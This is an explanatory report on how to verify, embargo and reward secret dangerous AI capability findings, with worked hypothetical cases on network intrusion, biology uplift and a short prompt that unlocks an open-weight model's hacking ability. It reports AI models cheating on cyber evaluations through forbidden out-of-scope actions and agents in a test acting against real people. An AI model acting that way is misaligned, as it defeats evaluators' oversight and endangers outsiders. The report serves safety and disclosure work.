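The NSA told operators to hurry on the same day that it and two other agencies denied any immediate and widespread threat. These messages are compatible because operators may need to start now even if nobody can carry out an attack yet. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing cryptography also takes years. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, called the advice a "strategic call to arms" and not a tactical emergency.

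The American denial was also narrower than it sounded, because it ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread". The threat could still have been immediate for a few targets, or widespread but several years away. Whitehouse went further and said there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said people need not worry about their bank accounts.

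Timetables differed too. Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while NIST promised a more aggressive schedule for retiring older standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Outsiders will reasonably give more weight to the actions of people who know the details than to their descriptions of the danger. But the labs' deadline is imperfect evidence, because they had just urged everyone else to hurry and would have looked foolish moving slowly themselves.

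The public still did not know how strong the attacks were. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke the affected cryptography completely.

People therefore looked for clues in the technical guidance in which the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. Soghoian describes one specialist who tried to infer the secret from that list. Such inferences are risky because the NSA did not describe the methods as broken. Matishak and Martin report that none had its approval for national security systems, so the list may only reflect existing policy. An agency in this position could republish an old list word for word, so that outsiders have no changes to learn from.

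### How markets reacted

Bitcoin fell more than 8% on 3 December to about $51,000, its biggest one-day drop in two years, then recovered to about $54,000, according to *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026). *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a fall of over 10%, and Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports 13%. The figures probably differ because the reports used different times or starting prices. An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling to fears about cryptographic security after the NSA's call.

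The fall is poor evidence about the secret findings. Days earlier, rumours about Anthropic's lattice research had pushed the price down to just under $58,000. It rebounded about a day later, once the company had published the papers and explained that they posed no practical danger. Traders were reacting to their fears and had no better knowledge of what the labs had found.

Even so, the price movement shows that someone can profit from knowing a finding exists without knowing how the method works. A person who knew the warning was coming and bet $10 million against Bitcoin could have made about $800,000 from an 8% fall. The trading ban in an evaluator's contract should therefore also apply to officials, company staff and anyone else who sees an announcement in advance.

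### Should the labs have spoken?

Anthropic and OpenAI said they test whether their models can attack cryptography because they want to know what a model can do before releasing it, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also noted that other countries have research labs too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it.

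Most of this is a case for doing the research, in reply to people who want to restrict it. The case for announcing the results is that thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography, and few will do so quickly without being told why. By 5 December the labs had little choice but to announce them, since the government had already revealed that the discoveries existed and a newspaper had named the companies.

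Soghoian mainly complains that the public learned so little. He fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration that costs far more than a planned one and takes important systems offline. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and may lose access to more information if they speak. Their silence left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful public source of technical information. He also wants people outside the national security agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret, and doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers attacks on mathematics.

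Other experts thought the public had overreacted. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But the official warning was unusual enough to cause alarm. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

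The agencies were probably right to warn people, because defenders need years to prepare and a vague warning helps attackers only modestly. But they could have avoided much of the confusion by saying on 2 December that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. This would have revealed very little, since the guidance to operators already included adopting the lattice-based standards. They could also have asked an independent panel to publish a severity grade, so that the public knew how strong the attacks were without a target being named. A programme that expects to announce a secret finding should agree on the wording and timing with every organisation that knows about it, and state on the first day what it can usefully rule out.

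### Silence leaks too

Ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to their work. He found none, and noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April urging the Soviet Union to build one.

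The Soviet government restarted its nuclear research later that year, but the letter may not have been the reason, since Soviet spies had already reported on British work towards a bomb. The episode is still good evidence that an informed reader can detect secrecy using only a library.

Such an inference is stronger when people normally publish more. If a field produces two papers a month at random times, the chance of three months without any is e^−6, or about one in 400. In a field that produces two papers a year, the same gap happens by chance about 60% of the time. A reader also has to rule out ordinary explanations. War could have taken physicists away from research, so a gap would be more telling if it affected one subject while the same journals and laboratories kept publishing on others.

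If an AI lab that regularly publishes its models' biology scores omits them from one report, readers will suspect a dangerous result. A lab can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which kinds of results it will always publish and which it will always withhold. It can also delay all results in a sensitive field by the same amount of time, so that a delay doesn't single out the dangerous ones. Both policies hold back some harmless work, and they do little good if the lab adopts them only after it has something to hide.

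A new safeguard can reveal a secret in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If a model suddenly refused questions about one algorithm while still answering questions about similar ones, users could infer that the secret concerned that algorithm. The safeguard therefore has to cover a broad class of questions, including many that legitimate researchers need answered.

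### How soon someone else finds the same thing

All these precautions help only until somebody else makes the same discovery. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret, for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year, and that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure.

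In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much faster pace. They examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The difference may come from the samples, because Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to makers, which are probably easier to find than those a professional group keeps for years. Ablon and Bogart also could not count discoveries that other groups kept secret, so their figure may be too low.

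The table shows how much these rates matter for an embargo. All the figures assume a constant rate. The last row illustrates what would happen if AI made rediscovery ten times as fast as in the RAND study, but that speedup is not an estimate.

| Pace of rediscovery | Found by others within 90 days | Within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's estimate | 1.4% | 5.7% | 25% |
| Upper estimate in *Taking Stock* | 5% | 20% | 67% |
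| Ten times RAND's pace | 13% | 44% | 95% |

Events in 2026 suggest that AI has made some findings much faster to rediscover. Two teams reported the PHP fault on the same day, and Chainguard found it overnight after a hint. Separate attacks on HAWK appeared within weeks of each other, and a French researcher matched Google's secret circuits in about two months.

These cases don't establish a rate, because discoveries that nobody repeats don't make news the way near-simultaneous ones do. Some also resulted more from shared earlier research or hints than from AI. The December findings are even harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses but did not say whether they were the same ones, and both are withholding the exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one lab repeated the other's discovery, or how long that took.

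Better evidence would be easy to collect for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic could publish how often maintainers reply that someone else has already reported a flaw listed in its ledger, and how much time separated the two discoveries. A reward programme could publish the same figures for duplicate reports and use the measured rate when setting an embargo. That rate would partly depend on the programme's own announcements, since news of a finding sends more people looking for it.

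### What each mechanism reveals

The table assumes every mechanism works as intended. "Existence" means that a finding exists, "field" includes the affected model or product, and "method" includes any harmful output. "Nothing new" means people learn nothing beyond what they knew from an earlier step.

| Mechanism | Outsiders learn | Evaluator learns | Payer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading sheet with a code name | Nothing | Existence and strength | Existence and strength |
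| Salted hash posted alone | Existence | Existence | Existence |
| Hashes combined every week | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the registrar shares a finder's count |
| Escrow evaluation | Nothing | Everything | All but the method |
| Check split between two evaluators | Nothing | One sees the prompts, the other the answers | All but the method |
| Public zero-knowledge proof | All but the method | No evaluator | All but the method |
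| Private proof that a model gave a certain reply | Nothing | Everything | All but the method, if only the evaluator reads the reply |
| Sealed computer run by someone else | Nothing, though the host sees that a check ran | No human evaluator | All but the method |
| Sealed hardware owned by the finder | Nothing | No human evaluator | All but the method |
| Harmless substitute task | Field, if the task is public | Existence, field and rough strength, and sometimes the method | Existence, field and rough strength |
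| Hashed-answer benchmark | Existence, field and rough strength | The same | The same |
| Bounty run by a developer | Existence, field and sometimes strength, if the payment becomes known | Everything | Everything |
| Reward sent through an intermediary | Yearly totals | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Zero-knowledge contingent payment | The date and amount of a payment | No evaluator | Everything |
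| Early notice of a software flaw | Existence and field | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Public warning without details | Existence, and part of the field and strength | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Tiered access | All but the method, which only approved readers see | Everything | Everything, if approved as a reader |
| Hosted service that uses the method | Existence and field, while approved users also see results | Everything, if it runs the service | All but the method |
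| Unexplained silence | Sometimes existence and field | Nothing new | Nothing new |

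## Three dangerous AI findings taken through the procedure

The three findings below and their dates, budgets and people are invented. In each case, a charitable fund pays the finder. The fund hires a registrar and deposits the reward with an escrow agent before any report arrives. The tables give separate counts of people who know a finding exists and people who hold hazardous details, including details they produce while checking the finding.

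### A model that breaks into hardened networks

On 11 January 2027, two people at a small security firm watch an AI model break into their well-defended test network in six of eight runs. They gave it a goal and no other help. The model is a cheap hosted one running with its ordinary safeguards, and its developer has said it lacks this ability.

The claim is believable because stronger models already have the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The run counts below come from Constantin's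 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence but don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak.

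The models started on a machine attached to the network, without a login, and had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the network's research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists four conditions that made this easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. The results therefore show that a model can break into a well-built network that nobody is watching, but not how it would fare against a security team.

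The firm grades its finding high because attackers could cause long failures of essential services, almost anyone with an account could try, and others will probably notice the ability within weeks. One criterion for OpenAI's "Critical" level is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The firm stops testing, has the registrar add a salted hash of its report to the weekly batch, and tells one contact at the fund.

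A program can confirm a break-in, so the fund has several ways to check the claim.

| Form of proof | What it would establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own test range | That the firm's logs record break-ins | The firm could have planted an easy way in |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a secret exploit works on one program | A 15-hour attack on a whole network is far too long to prove |
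| An evaluator's private range | That the model breaks in unaided | Somebody has to build the range beforehand |

The fund chooses an evaluator with a private range. Because the model needed only a goal, the evaluator can repeat the test without seeing the firm's logs. If the model fails on the new range, the firm's setup probably helped it succeed in the first test, and the fund should instead treat the report as one about an elicitation method.

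At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, ten runs of the new model and ten of an older one would cost about $3,360. The range would cost more, since AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. The fund could hire a company such as Irregular, which found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did that work with OpenAI, so the fund would first have to ask whether the company also works for the developer in this case.

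The evaluator hides a marker on a protected machine, and a program checks whether the model retrieves it. Someone still has to read the logs to check whether the model cheated. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber evaluations by taking out-of-scope or forbidden actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten runs includes an attempt to cheat is about 74%.

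The range can also endanger outsiders. OpenAI described incidents at two external evaluators, AISI and Irregular, in 2026. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. Irregular had meant to isolate its test but misconfigured it. Before each batch of runs, the fund's evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the range and cancel the batch if the attempt succeeds.

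| Date in 2027 | Step | Know the finding exists | Hold hazardous details | Fund has spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The firm sees the break-ins and stops | 2 | 2 | $0 |
| 12 January | The registrar receives the hash | 3 | 2 | $0 |
| 13 January | The firm tells the fund's contact | 4 | 2 | $0 |
| 18 January | Three evaluators start work | 7 | 5 | $40,000 |
| 1 February | The claim holds up, the fund makes the first payment, and four of the developer's engineers get the logs | 11 | 9 | $75,000 |
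| 8 February | Five officials at the national cyber agency get the verdict | 16 | 9 | $75,000 |
| 15 March | The developer's new safeguards pass a test, and the fund publishes a notice | The public | 9 | $80,000 |
| 2 August | The fund makes the final payment | The public | 9 | $105,000 |

The first payment is $35,000. The final payment is $25,000, which is more than the $20,000 that early publication would be worth to the firm. If the logs contain unknown flaws in real software, the firm reports each flaw to that software's maintainers. The table omits the maintainers because they learn about one flaw but not about the model.

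The fund publishes the notice of severity once the developer's new safeguards pass an outside test, or on 2 May, 90 days after the verdict, if they have not passed by then. The notice gives the success rate and the test conditions, but the logs stay private. The public will then know that a cheap model can do this, but still only nine people will have the details.

The fund's most disputable choice is to name the model in the notice, but this is probably right here, provided that the safeguards come first. Naming the model saves attackers the trouble of comparing models, and safeguards that pass a test in March may fail in April. But an organised criminal group could afford to make the comparison itself, since testing ten models ten times each would cost about $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Businesses that use the model also need to know what their own staff and software agents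 could do with it. AISI named the OpenAI models 18 days after it finished testing the newer one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### A model that helps novices with dangerous biology

On 1 March 2027, the teacher of a laboratory course sees four of six beginners complete a difficult but harmless exercise with an AI model's help. In earlier years, almost no beginner managed it. The same skills would help someone make a dangerous virus.

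The teacher grades the finding high because the possible harm is mass casualties, even though an attacker would also need materials and time. No program can check this claim. The usual test is a randomised trial, which is slow and can easily be inconclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

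The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction in success or a more than twofold increase.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If they attended as many sessions as the original participants and earned an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2.5 million.

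There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why the null result does not settle the question

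Even a precise null result would describe only the models and users of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the correct ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

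The models' bad advice had therefore stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

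The evidence from computer-based tests is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Many of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial, so a large gain on computer-based tasks may produce little gain in the laboratory. Newer models also have clear weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. The teacher's claim is plausible but unproven, so the fund needs a new test.

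### A small trial and a quick decision

A full trial would come too late. Hong and colleagues published nearly eight months after their first session, and developers had released newer models by then. The fund instead copies a design from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which an independent evaluator randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model and gave them all the same programming task. Comparing the two groups directly measures what the newer model adds.

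The fund recruits 20 novices for four weeks to repeat the teacher's harmless exercise, ten with the new model and ten with the old one. Six succeed with the new model and one with the old. If the models were equally helpful, the new model's group would do this well or better only about 3% of the time. A trial this small can detect only a large effect. If four had succeeded with the new model and two with the old, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

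A simulation would be even faster. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. But that test measures what the model can do on its own, and the teacher's claim is about beginners.

The sealed record includes the trial plan as well as the teacher's report. Hong and colleagues registered their plan publicly and used a public source of random numbers, drawn at times fixed beforehand, to assign the groups, so nobody could rig the assignment. Public registration would reveal the field of a secret finding, but a sealed plan that names a future draw prevents rigging equally well and also exposes later changes to the plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew which group each result came from, and they reported the change.

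| Date in 2027 | Step | Know the finding exists | Hold hazardous details | Fund has spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The teacher sees the results and stops the course | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 2 March | The registrar receives the hash | 2 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 March | The teacher tells the fund's contact | 3 | 1 | $0 |
| 15 March | A virologist, an AI tester and a statistician read the course records | 6 | 4 | $20,000 |
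| 12 April | The trial begins with four staff | 10 | 4 | $150,000 |
| 17 May | The panel gives its verdict, the fund makes the first payment, and four of the developer's staff and two health officials are briefed | 16 | 8 | $200,000 |
| 1 September | Defences pass their tests, and the fund publishes the verdict | The public | 8 | $200,000 |
| 1 December | The fund makes the final payment | The public | 8 | $250,000 |

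The teacher receives $50,000 in May and $50,000 in December, and would keep the May payment even if a larger trial later found no effect. The panel rates the finding "partly reproduced" because it confirmed the help with a harmless exercise but not with a dangerous one. The developer has to test privately whether its safeguards would block the dangerous version.

The fund publishes the verdict only after an outside evaluator finds that the safeguards hold and companies that handle 90% of DNA orders pass a screening test. The records of the successful conversations go to a restricted archive, which reviews them every two years and may never release them.

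Information leaks mainly through the trial itself. Anyone who sees an advertisement recruiting novices for laboratory work with AI can guess the subject. The table excludes the 20 novices because nobody told them about the finding, but they leave with new skills and memories of the model's answers.

Critics could fairly object that one trial of 20 people is too little evidence for restricting a tool that many biologists use. Experts also tend to expect too much from AI in this field. In a survey for the 2025 trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. But waiting for a trial of 640 people would leave the model unrestricted for most of a year, and a downloadable model with the same ability might appear in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to restrict the relevant answers for six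 months, then lift the restriction unless new evidence supports it.

### A short method that works on a downloadable model

On 3 May 2027, a student finds that adding fewer than 200 words to a request makes an open-weight model good at breaking into networks. The model's developer had tried to prevent users from accessing that ability. Thousands of people already have copies, and nobody can recall or repair them.

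Small additions of this kind can matter more than the choice of model. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos, of 18 models, could break into a live network until testers added a cheap piece of software that let other models do the same. Some people are also ready to use such a method. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers already combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models".

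The student grades severity, users and defence as high. They don't know how soon others will find the method, so they grade that as high too. A long random salt protects the sealed record.

The method is short enough to memorise, so the best check lets nobody read it. The model's weights are public, so the fund can load them into a sealed computer without the developer's help. Two evaluators run the computer in their own locked room, and the student enters the method in encrypted form. A program rejects anything longer than 200 words, picks a private test network the student has never seen, and reports only how many attempts succeed. The length limit and the unfamiliar target make it hard to hide a finished attack in the submission.

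Since nobody reads the logs, nobody would see the model cheat. The program therefore makes ten attempts with the method and ten without it on the same network. An accidental weakness in the network would probably help the model in both sets. Eight of the ten attempts with the method succeed, and none of the others do. If each attempt cost $168 and sealing multiplied the cost by five, the 20 attempts would cost $16,800.

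| Date | Step | Know the finding exists | Know the method | Fund has spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The student finds the method and stops | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 4 May 2027 | The registrar receives the hash | 2 | 1 | $0 |
| 5 May 2027 | The student tells the fund's contact | 3 | 1 | $0 |
| 17 May 2027 | Two evaluators run the sealed check | 5 | 1 | $60,000 |
| 31 May 2027 | The fund makes the first payment, and two board members discuss a notice | 7 | 1 | $90,000 |
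| 14 June 2027 | Two of the developer's engineers get the method, to protect the next model | 9 | 3 | $90,000 |
| 31 May 2029 | The fund makes the last payment | 9 | 3 | $150,000 |

An embargo on this method has no natural end, so a single final payment would not keep the student quiet for long. The fund pays $30,000 at once, $10,000 each after six, 12 and 18 months, and $30,000 after two years. Until the last payment, the student would lose at least $30,000 by publishing, but after that the fund can rely only on the student's goodwill.

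The release trigger is met when ordinary prompts bring out the same ability in this model or another that anyone can download. An evaluator tests for this every 90 days. Evidence that attackers are using the method would also justify an immediate warning, which the fund writes in June so that it can publish within a day. Even then, the fund would not release the 200 words.

### Should the fund warn the public about the method?

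The case for a notice is that hospitals and businesses face a danger they don't know about. Other developers may be about to release models with the same weakness, and attackers may already have the method, in which case staying silent would help only the attackers. Governments have published warnings about a model's abilities without giving hazardous instructions. In July 2026, for example, the British and American AI institutes jointly released a Chinese model's test scores in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

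But attackers could not learn from those scores that a few words would unlock something more, as they could from a notice about the student's finding. They could then search for the words on their own computers, where no company can see them or close their accounts. They could automate the search and run it for weeks. The notice would give defenders little to act on. The National Cyber Security Centre says AI-assisted attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, so a hospital that reads the notice would mostly do what it should already be doing.

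The fund should not publish a specific notice before a trigger occurs. It can ask a government institute to issue standing advice, covering many models without pointing to this one, that any ability a developer has held back in an open-weight model may return. Two engineers at the developer can use the method to test the next release, and the fund's contact can privately ask other developers to run a broader check.

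This decision gives a handful of people the power to keep a danger from everyone else, and they could be wrong. They also can't be sure the secret will hold. If each person has the illustrative 2% annual chance of leaking, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the nine reveals the finding's existence within two years, and an 11% chance that at least one of the three reveals the method. An outside appeals body should therefore review the secrecy every 90 days and have the power to order a warning.

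### How an auditor would recognise a failing programme

An auditor can't judge a programme by the disasters it prevented, since nobody sees them. The records of individual findings are more useful.

| Sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Staff need days to list who holds a finding's details | Nobody controls the copies |
| More embargoes end in leaks than in planned releases | Too many readers, or triggers that never occur |
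| Verdicts often take more than three months | Downloadable models may catch up before anyone acts |
| Evaluators have never reported "not reproduced" | The tests are too easy, or staff pass on only safe claims |
| Every break-in on a test range uses the same route | The models are exploiting a setup error |
| Checks of low grades never change one | The checkers are copying the first answer |
| Final payments arrive late | Finders lose their reason to stay quiet |
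| Restrictions renew with the same wording each time | Nobody is reviewing them |
| Finders who have used the programme once publish their next finding elsewhere | It pays too little, or treats them badly |

A single sign of a leak may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should compare the total with what chance would produce. Suppose a programme has handled 20 findings, each with six readers for half a year. At an annual leak rate of 2% per reader, the auditor should expect about 1.2 leaks over those 60 reader-years. Five or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If that many occur, either the readers are careless or the 2% assumption was wrong, and in both cases the programme should shorten its reader lists.

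Reported accidents need more care, because an honest programme may record more of them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded after agents in a cyber test took action against real people. The institute published an incident report in August, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October. An evaluator that runs similar tests and reports no accidents may be more careful, or it may not be monitoring its tests. The auditor should ask for its monitoring records and choose a few runs to read in full.

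The auditor can also submit a harmless fake finding. It would show how long each step takes, whether the evaluator rejects a false claim, and whether staff ask for more detail than they need. If each reader receives the report under a different code name, the auditor can trace a leaked name to the person who leaked it. The escrow agent has to know about the test so that the fund doesn't pay a reward for the fake finding.
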